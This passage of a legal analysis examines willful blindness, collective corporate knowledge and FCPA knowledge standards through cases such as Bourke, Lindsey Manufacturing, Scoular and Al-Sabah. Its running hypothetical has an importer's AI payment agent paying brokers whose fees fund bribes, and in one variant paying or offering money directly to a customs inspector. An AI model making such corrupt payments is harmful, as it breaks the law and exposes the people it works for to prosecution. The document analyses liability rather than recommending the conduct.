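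They left the government another way to prove its case. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning facts that made its claims false, the plaintiff may be able to show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. An importer whose engineers have nobody to tell about odd payments, and whose finance chief can cancel a review without asking what it has found, arguably has such a structure. The False Claims Act expressly covers reckless disregard, so a badly designed organization can be enough. Under a statute that requires knowledge, however, a prosecutor would have to show that someone meant the structure to keep the firm ignorant.

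Nyquist and colleagues collect other decisions with the same tendency. In 1988, a New York federal court accepted that a company may have the collective knowledge of its employees, but held that it does not have a culpable state of mind unless at least one employee does. In 2015, the judge in the prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric over pipeline safety refused to dismiss charges that prosecutors had obtained by pointing grand jurors to the actions of all the company's employees. At trial, however, he told the jury that it needed to find that a particular employee had acted willfully.

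The Justice Department has moved in the same direction. In its June 2025 FCPA guidelines, it told prosecutors to focus on individuals' crimes and "not attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". That December, senior officials said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they also had enough evidence to charge an individual. This policy allows exceptions, and a later administration could reverse it while past payments can still be prosecuted.

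### Whether one person must hold both

Even a court that accepted collective knowledge should not find the importer willfully blind in the case of the engineer and the finance chief. Combining the engineer's belief with the finance chief's decision does not show that she made the decision because of that belief. *Global-Tech* requires deliberate actions to avoid learning the fact, and the finance chief acted to save money, whatever the engineer knew.

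So the same person must both believe that the fact is probably true and avoid confirming it. This could still happen if the engineer emails the finance chief to warn her that she will not like what the review shows about the broker. If she believes him and cancels the review so as not to find out, she meets both conditions.

Diamantis describes a gas company whose lawyers know the safety standards and whose field staff know how the pipeline is running. An executive who worries about criminal liability stops the two groups from communicating. Diamantis considers this morally equivalent to knowledge, but he thinks willful blindness would not apply, because the executive is keeping other people ignorant rather than herself.

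That is too generous to an executive who suspects a violation and would otherwise have seen the two departments' findings, because cutting the channel keeps her ignorant too. Diamantis is right about an executive who divides up information as a general precaution, before she suspects anything in particular. Nyquist and colleagues treat the law on such deliberate siloing as unsettled. They warn that prosecutors might argue that the company's policies show its guilty state of mind, without relying on any one employee.

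### Whether an unread log is knowledge

If the log goes unread, the importer has information that no employee has taken in. Diamantis uses an example to explain the difference between information and knowledge. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has enough information to tell whether she has five dollars, but she does not know until she adds the amounts and gets $4.94. The importer's log contains less information than she has, because no calculation from its entries would show where a broker's fee went.

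Neither *respondeat superior* nor collective knowledge makes the importer count as knowing what the log contains, because both doctrines start from what employees know and no employee knows what is in the log. Diamantis argues that courts applying collective knowledge have in practice gone further and treated companies as knowing whatever follows from their employees' combined knowledge. He objects that this treats a company as logically omniscient, as if it had drawn every possible conclusion from the facts it holds.

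His alternative would attribute only some of those conclusions to the company, depending on how much effort it would need to gather the information and draw the conclusion, and on whether the conclusion was obvious enough that comparable companies would have drawn it. Effort counts against the importer, since reviewing the payments to intermediaries would cost little compared with the payments themselves. Obviousness depends on the invoices. Other importers might well suspect round sums for "expedited handling" at one port, but not an ordinary-looking handling fee.

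This test is more sensible than attributing everything or nothing, but its comparison with other companies is weak while AI agents are new. If most companies that use agents don't read the logs, the importer can argue that its competitors would not have noticed the bribes either. The test also comes close to a negligence standard. Diamantis wants the test to match what people ordinarily call knowledge, but few people would say a firm knew of a pattern that nobody in it had noticed.

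### The firm's systems as part of its mind

The AI agent may have detected the pattern even if no person did. Diamantis, in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, would let that detection count as the firm's. He adapts a philosophical thesis that a mind includes any system that sufficiently assists thought, even a rolodex or a calculator. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the standard example in 1998: a man with memory loss writes addresses in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory. Diamantis proposes that a company's mind likewise includes the algorithms integral to its thinking. His related article *Algorithms Acting Badly* argues that companies control their algorithms and benefit from them, so the law should be able to treat an algorithm's conduct as the company's own.

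Together, these proposals could close the gap in the hospital example. The hospital would count as having chosen codes that did not match the treatments, and as knowing what the real treatments were. For the importer, the result would depend on what its agent had processed. The importer would count as knowing about the bribe if a broker wrote to the agent that $1,000 was "for the inspector" and the agent paid, but not if the agent received only an invoice for handling.

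Critics can object that this turns every record into knowledge. The importer's agent makes 48,000 payments a year, most with an invoice and perhaps a few messages. If all those records were part of the importer's mind, the importer would "know" whatever an investigator later found in them. Perrier, who builds on Diamantis, limits the problem by counting as knowledge only what a firm could establish quickly and reliably.

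The original thesis implies a stricter limit. The man's notebook is part of his mind because he consults and trusts it. By the same reasoning, a log that nobody consults should not count as part of the importer's mind. But if the agent looks up past payments in the log when it chooses a broker, the log works as a memory, even though no human reads it.

Courts would still have trouble deciding what an agent had understood. Its records might include a note that a surcharge "speeds release", but Perrier acknowledges that it is often unclear whether a model's written reasoning contributes to its decisions. The proposal could also encourage firms to give their agents as little memory as possible. Diamantis recognizes a similar problem in ordinary compliance work, where audits that help a company prevent crime can also give it the knowledge that makes it guilty.

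### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

English law puts much more weight on an employee's rank. Under the older rule, prosecutors usually had to prove that someone who was the company's "directing mind and will" had the guilty state of mind. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords held that the manager of one supermarket was not such a person, so Tesco could blame him when the store failed to honor an advertised price.

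The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the rule for economic crimes, including bribery. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits one of these offenses while acting within the actual or apparent scope of her authority. A senior manager is anyone, whatever her job title, who plays a significant role in managing or organizing all or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how that is done.

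The importer's logistics manager could well qualify as a senior manager, because customs clearance is a substantial part of what an importer does. An accounts clerk who knowingly approved a bribe probably would not, although in the United States the clerk's guilt could be enough to convict the company. The Act does not help in the case of the engineer and the finance chief. The finance chief is senior and the engineer probably is not, but neither has committed bribery, and the Act has no provision for combining their beliefs and choices. The Act would not cover the hospital either, because software cannot be a senior manager. For firms with no guilty manager, the United Kingdom relies mainly on separate offenses of failing to prevent a crime.

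### Systems intentionality in Australia

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor whose work Perrier cites, would infer a company's state of mind from the systems, policies and practices it runs, without requiring a guilty individual. Her theory is called systems intentionality. A system is a way of getting something done, so a company that adopts one and keeps it in place reveals what it means to do, while one employee's slip reveals much less. Diamantis (2016), in *Corporate Criminal Minds*, made a similar proposal for the United States. Jurors would view the company as a whole and infer its mental state from its acts and circumstances, as they do with people.

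The facts of *Productivity Partners v ACCC*, a 2024 decision of the High Court of Australia, fit the theory well. A private college removed two checks on students signed up by outside recruiters, although it knew recruiters might enroll unsuitable people. Many students ended up with government loan debts for courses they never took part in, and the court held that the college had acted unconscionably. The case does not establish that a system alone can prove criminal knowledge, because it was a civil case under consumer law and managers knew of the risk.

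On this view, the importer's arrangements show that it wants its goods within 48 hours and does not much care whom it pays. That may be reckless if the firm understands the risk. But the arrangements do not show that the firm believes bribes are highly probable, because an importer that had never heard of customs corruption could run the same system. The evidence of such a belief would be much stronger if the system had a feature that made sense only for a firm that expected bribes, such as a review that covers every payee except the brokers at one port. It would also be stronger if the importer received complaints about a broker and changed nothing.

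Systems intentionality could cover the engineer and the finance chief where the American doctrines do not. A court could consider the engineer's lack of a channel for reporting odd payments together with the finance chief's ability to cancel the review without asking what it had found. But an honest, disorganized firm can have the same features, so the court should want some evidence that the importer preferred not to know.

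Australia's federal Criminal Code already has a related rule for crimes such as foreign bribery. Prosecutors can prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" non-compliance. An importer would be at risk if it praised its manager for fast customs clearance and brushed off questions about how she achieved it. However, the Code attributes a criminal act to a company only when an employee, agent or officer commits it, and Parliament had people in mind when it wrote those terms in 1995. A prosecutor would probably have to argue that the manager paid the bribe herself, using software.

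## Willful blindness in foreign bribery law

If the importer's broker bribes a foreign inspector, the FCPA is the American statute most likely to apply. Its definition of knowledge resembles the *Global-Tech* test but does not mention avoiding the truth. So a manager who strongly suspected bribery and simply never opened the log could count as knowing about it under the FCPA, even if she would not be willfully blind under *Global-Tech*.

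### What prosecutors must prove

An American importer without listed shares falls under the U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices by domestic concerns*, which closely matches the ban for listed companies. In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order re Select Jury Instructions* (2012), Judge James Selna listed the elements of the offense for an upcoming trial:

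1. The defendant is an American business or person, or someone acting for one, such as an officer or employee.
2. The defendant acted corruptly and willfully.
3. The defendant used the mail, wires or another means of interstate commerce.
4. The defendant offered, paid, promised or authorized something of value.
5. The recipient was someone the defendant knew or believed to be a foreign official, or someone who the defendant knew would pass at least part of it to such an official.
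6. The purpose was to influence an official decision, induce a breach of duty, secure an improper advantage, or get the official to use influence with the government.
7. The payment was meant to help obtain or retain business.

Customs bribes can meet the last element even though they win no contracts. In *United States v. Kay*, the Fifth Circuit held that bribes to reduce customs duties can help a company obtain or retain business. It later upheld the convictions of two executives whose rice company had paid Haitian officials, although such payments were "business as usual" in Haiti at the time.

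The importer has a better defense in the exception for routine governmental action. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers*, the version for listed companies, exempts payments to speed up such actions, which include loading cargo and scheduling inspections of goods in transit. If the inspector's $1,000 only moved the container up the queue for an inspection that it then passed, the FCPA may not forbid the payment. If he skipped the inspection or ignored undeclared goods, the exception does not apply. The importer could not tell from its log which of these happened. We assume from here on that he skipped the inspection.

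### Whether the definition drops deliberate avoidance

| Point | *Global-Tech* | FCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of belief | The defendant subjectively believes there is a high probability | The person is aware of a high probability |
| What the belief concerns | A fact | "A particular circumstance" |
| Avoidance | The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning the fact | No requirement |
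| Belief in innocence | The opinion states no exception, though some courts add one | No knowledge if the person actually believes the circumstance does not exist |

The FCPA also treats a firm belief that something is true as knowledge. The two standards are close on the first point in the table. Selna declined to add the word "subjective" to the FCPA definition, but nobody can be aware of a probability that has never occurred to her. A manager who suspects nothing therefore meets neither standard, however careless she is.

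The two standards do differ on avoidance, at least on paper. A defendant could try to close the gap by citing the history of the statute's definition, which Congress added in 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* explains that Congress meant the new standard to include "conscious disregard" and "willful blindness". Compliance Week's *Deliberate Ignorance and the FCPA* likewise describes an intention to defeat the "head-in-the-sand" defense. The defendant would argue that if Congress was writing the willful blindness doctrine into the statute, courts should apply it as the Supreme Court now defines it, including its requirement of deliberate avoidance.

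This argument is weak. Congress chose wording almost identical to the Model Penal Code's, which has no avoidance requirement, and it did so 23 years before *Global-Tech*. Selna also declined to require a link between awareness of a high probability and "knowing disregard". He found *Global-Tech* unhelpful because it was a civil patent case with no statutory definition of knowledge to apply. His order is only one trial judge's pretrial ruling, but it follows the statute's text. Courts have little reason to replace a definition Congress wrote with one that judges developed for statutes that don't define the word.

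Defendants have a better textual argument about the word "circumstance". The statute's general definition of knowing covers conduct, circumstances and results, but the high-probability clause mentions only circumstances. A person knows of a future result if she is aware that it is substantially certain. A broker's later payment to an inspector looks more like a result of the importer's payment than a circumstance that already exists. If a court agreed, awareness of a high probability would not be enough, and the manager would have to be substantially certain of the bribe or firmly believe that it would happen.

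Prosecutors could answer that the broker's arrangement with the inspector is a circumstance that already exists when the importer pays. That answer is persuasive if the broker bribes regularly, but less so if the broker improvises after a container gets stuck. The word "particular" also helps defendants, because it is harder for prosecutors to rely on a defendant's belief that some unidentified payment in a large group is probably a bribe.

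Because the FCPA has no avoidance requirement, the importer loses most of its arguments about unread logs, old settings and reasons for not monitoring. If its manager is aware of a high probability that the broker bribes inspectors, she has the knowledge that the FCPA requires, whether she disabled the log or just never looked at it. Her best defense would be the exception for a person who actually believes that no bribe exists. She could rely on it if she had asked the broker for the official receipts, received convincing forgeries and believed them. She would not qualify if she simply had no opinion about the broker, though that might mean she was never aware of a high probability of bribery.

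### What Frederic Bourke had heard

The leading appeals decision on conscious avoidance under the FCPA concerns an investor in Azerbaijan. In the late 1990s the country was privatizing state companies by issuing vouchers to its citizens. Viktor Kozeny, an entrepreneur, bought about $200 million worth of vouchers, hoping to acquire the state oil company, a sale the president had to approve. According to *United States v. Kozeny* (Pooler, 2011), a senior official demanded an "entry fee" of $8 million to $12 million and two-thirds of the venture's vouchers, which would let officials share in the profits without investing anything. Kozeny agreed to pay.

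Frederic Bourke, a co-founder of the handbag company Dooney & Bourke, invested in the venture through a company that put in about $8 million. He knew that *Fortune* magazine had called Kozeny the "Pirate of Prague", a name Kozeny had earned through privatization fraud in the Czech Republic. Kozeny's lawyer, Hans Bodmer, testified that he had explained the officials' two-thirds share to Bourke during a walk in Baku in February 1998. A Kozeny employee testified that Bourke had asked him whether "Viktor" had given the officials enough money.

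Bodmer said Bourke first asked about the arrangement on a day when, flight records showed, Bourke had not yet arrived in Azerbaijan. Scheindlin (2009), in *Opinion and Order*, still refused Bourke a new trial. She reasoned that jurors could discount dates from more than ten years earlier and still believe the witnesses' accounts of the conversations.

The best evidence of avoidance was a recording of a call that Bourke and another investor held with their lawyers. Scheindlin dates the call to May 1998; the appeals opinion gives 1999, but that does not fit the order of events. Bourke asked what an investor should do if, at a dinner, one of Kozeny's people mentioned paying an official "ten million bucks". He also asked whether the others thought business in that part of the world "is done at arm's length". One of Bourke's lawyers testified to warning him that he could not just look the other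 way if he thought there might be bribes.

The two investors then arranged for separate American advisory companies, which were supposed to shield them from liability for corrupt payments. On July 1, 1998, Bourke joined the boards of these companies instead of the board of Kozeny's main company. In return, he received one percent of the main company. According to Scheindlin, Bourke's investment vehicle invested another $1 million that month. Pooler concluded that the structure let Bourke take part in the venture without gaining actual knowledge of what it was doing.

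An AI agent could serve the same purpose as Bourke's advisory companies if a manager used it to distance herself from a broker she had just asked her lawyer about. But the companies incriminated Bourke mainly because of the call that came before them. Many investors use separate companies, and many firms automate payments, for reasons unrelated to bribery.

### Why the instruction did not punish carelessness

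Scheindlin had told the jurors that they could infer knowledge from conscious avoidance only if Bourke suspected the bribery, realized it was highly probable, and avoided confirming it "because he wanted to be able to deny knowledge". This required more than the FCPA's definition does, and more even than *Global-Tech*, which does not require a wish to deny knowledge later. She added that Bourke did not have the required knowledge if he had negligently failed to learn the truth or had actually believed that the transaction was legal.

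Bourke argued on appeal that jurors might still have convicted him for being less careful than other investors. The investment firm Texas Pacific Group had considered the same venture, but its lawyer, James Rossman, met Bodmer in Switzerland, examined documents and advised against what he called "a dumb investment". A colleague of Rossman's client had traveled to Azerbaijan on the same trip as Bourke. Prosecutors used their testimony to argue that Bourke could have asked his own lawyers to make similar inquiries.

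Pooler rejected Bourke's argument, reasoning that the comparison was fair because Bourke had access to the same sources, including Bodmer, and other evidence showed that he had serious concerns and worked to avoid learning more. The trial judge had also told the jurors not to convict for negligence, and Pooler saw no reason to think they had ignored that instruction. By contrast, the appeals court upheld the exclusion of testimony about Columbia University's due diligence. Columbia had invested through a hedge fund, and the official responsible had neither visited Azerbaijan nor met Kozeny.

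The same reasoning would apply if one of the importer's competitors had questioned the broker's fees and stopped using him. A jury could infer much more about the importer's manager from the competitor's conduct if she had received the same invoices and heard the same rumors. Without proof that she suspected bribery, though, that conduct would show only that the competitor was more careful.

Bourke's case gives limited guidance on the legal test. Prosecutors argued mainly that he actually knew about the bribery, and the verdict does not show whether jurors agreed or relied on conscious avoidance. They convicted him of conspiring to violate the FCPA and of lying to the FBI, but acquitted him of a money-laundering conspiracy. Mondaq reports that Scheindlin sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and a $1 million fine. Pooler did not have to decide whether the FCPA requires avoidance, because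 the jury instruction already required it. Selna later wrote that prosecutors in Bourke's case had taken on a burden the statute did not impose.

### The prosecutor who covered his eyes

Lindsey Manufacturing sold emergency equipment to Mexico's state electricity company through an intermediary, Enrique Aguilar, and paid his company $5.9 million. Prosecutors alleged that part of the money went to officials as bribes and that two Lindsey executives knew it. At the trial in Los Angeles in 2011, Judge Howard Matz refused to give the jury either of the prosecution's two proposed instructions on willful blindness. Instead, he gave them the FCPA's definition of "knowing" almost word for word.

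In his closing argument, a prosecutor began explaining that the law does not let people "turn a blind eye", and the defense objected. He then argued that the executives were not allowed to see all the red flags (facts that would make a reasonable person suspect wrongdoing) "and then close their eyes", covering his own eyes with his hands as he said it. The jury convicted the company and both executives.

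Matz threw out the convictions that December because of repeated government misconduct. In his order, he wrote that the closing argument had misstated the law and that the misstatement had "undoubtedly resonated" with at least some jurors (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2011). He also wrote that an FBI agent had sworn to the grand jury that one executive, asked what the intermediary's commission was for, replied that he "didn't want to know". The government later acknowledged that the executive had never said this. The Justice Department dropped the case in May 2012, according to NACDL, the national association of criminal defense lawyers.

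The Mondaq article, by the law firm Morrison & Foerster, treats the Bourke and Lindsey rulings as contradictory authority on how much knowledge the FCPA requires. The rulings do differ, but Matz's refusal in Lindsey was not clearly a victory for the defense on the legal standard. His jury instruction required prosecutors to prove less than Scheindlin's did in Bourke, because they did not have to show that a defendant had avoided learning the truth.

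His objection makes more sense because the prosecutor's gesture left out awareness of a high probability, which can establish knowledge under the FCPA even if a person never closes her eyes. Closing her eyes to something she considers only possible is not knowledge. The prosecutor corrected himself by arguing that the executives were aware of a high probability that some of Aguilar's money would go to officials. Likewise, an unread log at the importer would not be enough to show knowledge without that awareness.

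### Paying a broker and paying an inspector

The FCPA's definition of knowledge matters most in its ban on paying "any person, while knowing" that all or part of the money will go to a foreign official. The importer's $1,400 payment to its broker fits this provision well. The manager did not make the payment herself, but the statute also covers authorizing one, and she gave the agent standing authority to pay the broker's invoices.

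She could reply that she authorized handling fees, not bribes. That is convincing if she trusted the broker, but much less so if she thought his fees very probably included money for inspectors and still let the agent keep paying him. Paul Weiss' *US Agricultural Company Enters Into $10M FCPA Resolution* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the Mexican subsidiary of Zimmer Biomet, a medical device maker, paid $980,774 to a customs broker's subagents, knowing that they would pass at least some of the money to customs officials.

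If the AI agent instead sends $1,000 straight to the inspector's personal account to get a container released, the relevant provision is the one on direct payments to officials. That provision lacks the words "while knowing", but under Selna's instruction the defendant must still have known or believed that the recipient was a foreign official. Prosecutors could use the FCPA's definition of knowledge to help prove this, because it applies whenever an offense requires knowledge of a circumstance. They would still need a person who was aware of a high probability that the agent was paying an official.

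If the agent bribed an official directly, prosecutors would look at what the manager expected the agent to do when a shipment got stuck, rather than what she believed about a broker. An earlier test in which the agent offered money to an inspector would be strong evidence of what she expected.

A direct payment would be easier to spot, since an inspector's name would appear in the log instead of a broker's. But if nobody opened the log or suspected such a payment, none of the importer's employees would be guilty, even though its software made the corrupt offer.

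### What "corruptly" requires, and from whom

Besides knowledge, the offense requires that the payer act corruptly. Selna's instruction defined this as acting voluntarily and intentionally, with a bad purpose, to achieve something unlawful, or something lawful by unlawful means. The payer must also intend to induce the official to misuse his position. The FCPA's definition of "knowing" does not define "corruptly", so awareness of a high probability cannot simply replace a corrupt purpose.

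A human must have that purpose, as with the hospital's billing agent, even if the importer's AI agent writes that paying the inspector will prevent an inspection. The broker may have had a corrupt motive, but that does not prove that the manager had one.

If a manager keeps paying a broker's surcharge because she expects it to persuade inspectors to skip inspections, she clearly has a corrupt purpose. That is true even if she dislikes bribery, because she has chosen it as her way of getting the goods through. The case is harder if she thinks the broker is probably bribing inspectors, but would prefer an honest broker and has put off replacing him. She may then have the knowledge the FCPA requires without intending that anyone misuse an official position.

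A jury might not believe her. Her 48-hour deadline gave her a reason to welcome the bribes, and leaving the agent free to pay month after month is some evidence that she accepted them as a method. That inference would be stronger if she had told the agent to clear containers "whatever it costs" after hearing about the broker's practices. But jurors could reasonably refuse to draw it if all they had was an unread log. A firm that failed to monitor its agent may have a better defense in arguing that it had no corrupt purpose than in arguing that it took no steps to avoid learning about the bribes.

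To punish an individual, prosecutors must also prove that she violated the ban "willfully", as the statute requires. Under the instructions in Bourke's trial and Selna's order, a defendant does not have to know about the FCPA, but she must intend to do something the law forbids. A manager who honestly thinks that "expedited handling" is an official service lacks that intention.

A conspiracy charge, like the one against Bourke, also requires an agreement, and Bourke's jury had to find that he knew the conspiracy's object and intended to achieve it. A manager who exchanges messages with the broker about paying inspectors may have made such an agreement, but a manager who sets up an AI agent and never contacts the broker probably hasn't made one with him.

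### Enforcement since June 2025

President Trump paused new FCPA investigations and enforcement actions in February 2025. The Justice Department ended the pause in June with guidelines that, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ FCPA Guidelines End the Enforcement Pause*, favor cases involving harm to American companies, national security, serious misconduct or drug cartels. Vedder's *DOJ Issues New FCPA Enforcement Guidelines* quotes a preference for "strong indicia of corrupt intent tied to particular individuals", such as substantial bribes and sophisticated concealment. These priorities make an importer whose employees suspected nothing an unlikely target, though they do not change what the statute forbids.

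Enforcement decreased but did not stop. In August 2025, the US Department of Justice declined to prosecute Liberty Mutual, whose Indian subsidiary had used intermediaries to pay $1.47 million in bribes to state-owned banks and had recorded the bribes as marketing expenses (Segall, Drew and Sawyer, 2026, *Anti-corruption enforcement and compliance*). Liberty Mutual had reported the conduct itself, and it agreed to give up almost $4.7 million in profits and improve its oversight of payments to third parties.

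On November 12, 2025, the telecommunications company TIGO Guatemala entered into a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to agreed terms. It was the first such FCPA agreement of Trump's second term, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Issues First FCPA Deferred Prosecution Agreement Under New Guidelines* (2025). Segall and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2018 the company made monthly payments, usually in cash, to members of Guatemala's Congress in return for support on legislation. Some of the cash was generated partly from drug-trafficking proceeds. TIGO and its parent company paid more than $118 million. The scheme was systematic, and their account does not suggest that the bribes went unnoticed because nobody read the payment records.

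The next case is much closer to the importer's. In July 2026 the Scoular Company, an agricultural business in Nebraska, agreed to pay more than $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials. According to the Justice Department's *Agricultural Company to Pay Over $10M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Case*, Scoular used customs brokers between 2013 and 2019 to get trains carrying corn and other products into Mexico, even when inspectors found soil in the cargo. The brokers paid officials about $2,000 a train and billed Scoular for "reinspection fees". The bribes came to more than $400,000 and saved Scoular more than $6.5 million.

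The Department did not need to rely on willful blindness because, by its account, the brokers paid the bribes at the direction of Scoular employees. Paul Weiss describes a 2013 email in which one broker, Carlos Alvelais, proposed a "fee" for every train to remove the risk of adverse findings by Mexican inspectors. In 2015, a member of his team told Scoular that a train found to contain soil had been released and that the bill would include $2,000 for the problem. Miller & Chevalier's *Crossing Borders* notes that the agreement cites evidence that employees knew of and approved the payments.

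Part of the money ultimately benefited people linked to a cartel. The Department acknowledged that Scoular did not know this, but cited the link among its reasons for the resolution. A cartel connection is not an element of FCPA bribery, so prosecutors could consider it in deciding whether to pursue the case without proving that Scoular knew of it. They did have evidence that employees knew about the bribes. Paul Weiss therefore reads too much into the warnings that accompanied the resolution when it suggests that they may indicate how broadly prosecutors will interpret knowledge.

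In Miller & Chevalier's 2024 survey, 60% of respondents with experience in Mexico reported significant corruption in customs there. A general warning like that would not be such evidence against the importer. The 2015 email about the train would be much stronger evidence, because it connected a failed inspection, a release and a charge.

If an AI agent had received that email and paid the $2,000, and no Scoular employee had read the message or arranged the bribes, prosecutors would have had to prove that someone responsible for the agent thought bribery was highly probable and acted corruptly. The Scoular settlement provides little support for prosecuting that case. It does give firms a reason to monitor payments, because the Department reduced Scoular's penalty by 25% for its cooperation and for improvements that included better payment review. Listed companies must also comply with the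 FCPA's separate accounting rules.

A firm that does not monitor its payments also has to consider what its broker might tell investigators. Alvelais pleaded guilty nine months before Scoular settled, and a judge later sentenced him to 18 months in prison. A broker facing prison has good reason to tell prosecutors about any conversation in which he explained his fees to the manager, even if the agent's log does not record it.

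## How courts separate negligence from deliberate ignorance

Outside the FCPA, a plaintiff or prosecutor who relies on willful blindness usually has to prove that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth. But careless firms and deliberately ignorant ones leave similar evidence, such as unread alerts, unasked questions and checks that stopped too soon. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three other states, decided two cases that depended on such evidence. In each, it ruled for a firm that had lost at trial. One was a lender that asked questions but stopped before it found a fraud, and the other was a credit union whose software produced warnings that nobody read.

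### Three loans to a fraudster

Between 2014 and 2016 Jean Agbodjogbe, who ran a restaurant in Baltimore, defrauded Alia Al-Sabah of nearly $7.8 million. She thought she was investing in his restaurant and in property, but he alone owned the companies that received her money. He then borrowed against two of the properties from World Business Lenders, which makes fast, expensive loans to businesses that banks turn away. Al-Sabah sued the lender for aiding the fraud, because its loans let him take cash out of property she might have recovered. Under Maryland law, she had to prove that the lender knew of the fraud or was willfully blind to it.

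*Al-Sabah v. World Business Lenders, LLC* (Agee, 2025) describes how a junior analyst at the lender noticed large wire transfers into the restaurant's account while reviewing a loan application in December 2015. The lender marked the file a "high fraud risk". Agbodjogbe told the analyst that the money was a gift from a wealthy Kuwaiti business partner, and the analyst obtained a tax return reporting more than $1 million in gifts from Al-Sabah. A vice president still suspected money laundering. The chief operating officer, Robert Pardes, thought checking the deposits was the job of Agbodjogbe's bank, but he had his staff call Agbodjogbe's accountant, who assured them that the gifts were legal.

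Agbodjogbe withdrew that application. The lender relied on the same answers when it lent him $600,000 in May 2016 and refinanced the loan for $1.2 million in August, both times with a New York apartment as collateral. Each time, the analyst asked him about the transfers again.

The third loan was harder to judge than the first two. On March 17, 2017, Al-Sabah sued Agbodjogbe for fraud. He asked the lender for more money the same day, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's pretrial ruling in *Al-Sabah v. World Business Lenders, LLC* (2022). This time he offered his own house as collateral, which he had bought with Al-Sabah's money. On March 20 she filed a lis pendens, a notice that a property is the subject of a lawsuit, and a title report soon alerted the lender to it. On March 24 someone at the lender searched Google for the name of Agbodjogbe's company and the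 word "scam", and opened the online docket of her lawsuit. On March 30 the lender paid out $360,000.

Meanwhile, a vice president had asked Agbodjogbe about the notice, and he had said that his lawyers were dealing with it. The lender asked the title company to check again, and the company sent a new report that left the notice out because it did not apply to the house. Al-Sabah had recorded it against the wrong property. The lender also got a letter from Agbodjogbe's lawyer stating that, after due inquiry, he knew of no lawsuit that could affect repayment.

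### Why the trial judge found willful blindness

Judge Stephanie Gallagher, who tried the case without a jury, found that the lender was not willfully blind when it made the first two loans, because its staff had followed up on their suspicions. She found that it was willfully blind when it made the third, because by then it knew that the person who had sent the large transfers was suing the borrower for fraud and claiming the house he was offering as security. She concluded that the lender chose not to investigate so that it could close the loan quickly.

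Gallagher did not accept that the title company's new report had settled the matter, because the lender had prompted it and the first 28 pages of the notice clearly identified the house and described the alleged fraud. She gave the lawyer's letter little weight because nothing showed that the lawyer knew about Al-Sabah's lawsuit. She awarded Al-Sabah $469,990 for the price of the house, plus $235,000 in punitive damages.

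### Why the appeals court saw negligence at most

In November 2025 three appeals judges unanimously reversed the finding on the third loan and ordered judgment for the lender on all three loans. Judge Agee wrote for the court that the lender's conduct was, at most, simple negligence.

He thought that Gallagher had attributed knowledge to the lender that it did not have. Its staff knew that a notice existed and was connected to a fraud suit between Al-Sabah and Agbodjogbe. But Al-Sabah's side conceded at oral argument that no evidence showed that anyone at the lender had seen what the notice or the complaint said, so the 28 pages could not show what the lender believed.

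Agee also thought that Gallagher had wrongly disregarded the professionals. If the title company was wrong about the house, it would have to compensate the lender, and the lawyer could be liable for a careless letter. Their opinions and the accountant's earlier assurances gave the lender reasonable grounds to stop investigating. Agee called reliance on several independent professionals the "mirror opposite" of willful blindness.

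The point about the unread notice also applies to any firm with an unread log. If the importer's manager knows that the log exists, a court following *Al-Sabah* should not assume that she knows what it contains. But the court still has to ask why she did not read it. Everyone accused of willful blindness can say that they did not read the incriminating document, so not having read it cannot defeat the claim by itself.

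The point about the professionals is less convincing. Title insurance covered the lender's losses if someone else had a claim to the house, but it was not evidence of whether Agbodjogbe was a fraudster. The accountant and the lawyer both worked for Agbodjogbe. Pentalpha's lawyer in *Global-Tech* could not give a useful opinion because he lacked the key fact. Gallagher made a similar point about the letter, and Agee answered that a licensed, independent lawyer had signed it and was accountable for it. That explains why a lender might safely rely on the letter in an ordinary transaction, but not why this lender relied on it after finding the lawsuit on its own.

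The reversal is defensible, but the lender's haste is a better reason for it than its reliance on professionals. Gallagher found that the lender failed to investigate because it wanted to close the loan quickly. Maryland's highest court defines a willfully blind person as someone who becomes suspicious and then "deliberately omits to make further enquiries" because he wishes to remain ignorant. Agee treated this as another way of stating the *Global-Tech* test, though it expressly covers omissions and the *Global-Tech* test does not. A lender in a hurry may not care what a complaint says, but that is different from wishing to remain ignorant of it.

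### The lender that asked less

Al-Sabah also sued a second lender, Sharestates, which lent Agbodjogbe's company $1.522 million and then another $210,000. The District of Maryland court found that Sharestates did much less checking than the first lender. It did not look into how Agbodjogbe had paid cash for $4 million of real estate. When an appraiser asked whether a value of $2.15 million or $2.175 million would work for the apartment, Sharestates answered that the higher figure "will do thanks".

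Sharestates won on every claim without a trial. Judge Gallagher rejected the claim that Sharestates had conspired with Agbodjogbe, reasoning that the company had investigated so little that nothing suggested it ever became suspicious. She wrote that a "shoddy underwriting process" is not the same as recognizing a fraud.

This is right given the meaning of willful blindness, since a firm that suspects nothing has nothing to avoid confirming. But it also gives firms a reason not to look, because the more careful lender faced a trial and stayed in the lawsuit until November 2025, while its careless competitor was out of it in April 2022.

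### Thousands of warnings that nobody read

In 2018 Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, received emails that seemed to come from its steel supplier and gave new bank details. The emails were badly written and came from a slightly wrong address, but Studco did not call the supplier to check. It sent four payments totaling $558,868.71 to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. The payment orders named the supplier, but the account belonged to Lesa Taylor, whom the fraudsters had also deceived. She passed the money on to them.

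The credit union's software compared the names on incoming payments with the names on its accounts. *Breaking Down 4th Circ. 'Actual Knowledge' Ruling For Banks* (Hail, Werlinger and Vazquez, 2025) reports that the software produced hundreds to thousands of mismatch warnings a day, including one showing that Taylor's name did not match. The software notified nobody, and the credit union did not routinely review the reports.

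Studco sued and won at trial. Spotts Fain's *Fourth Circuit* quotes the judge's finding that the credit union had no routines for getting important information to the person handling a transaction. The judge thought that with reasonable routines, the credit union would have discovered the mismatch when the first payment arrived.

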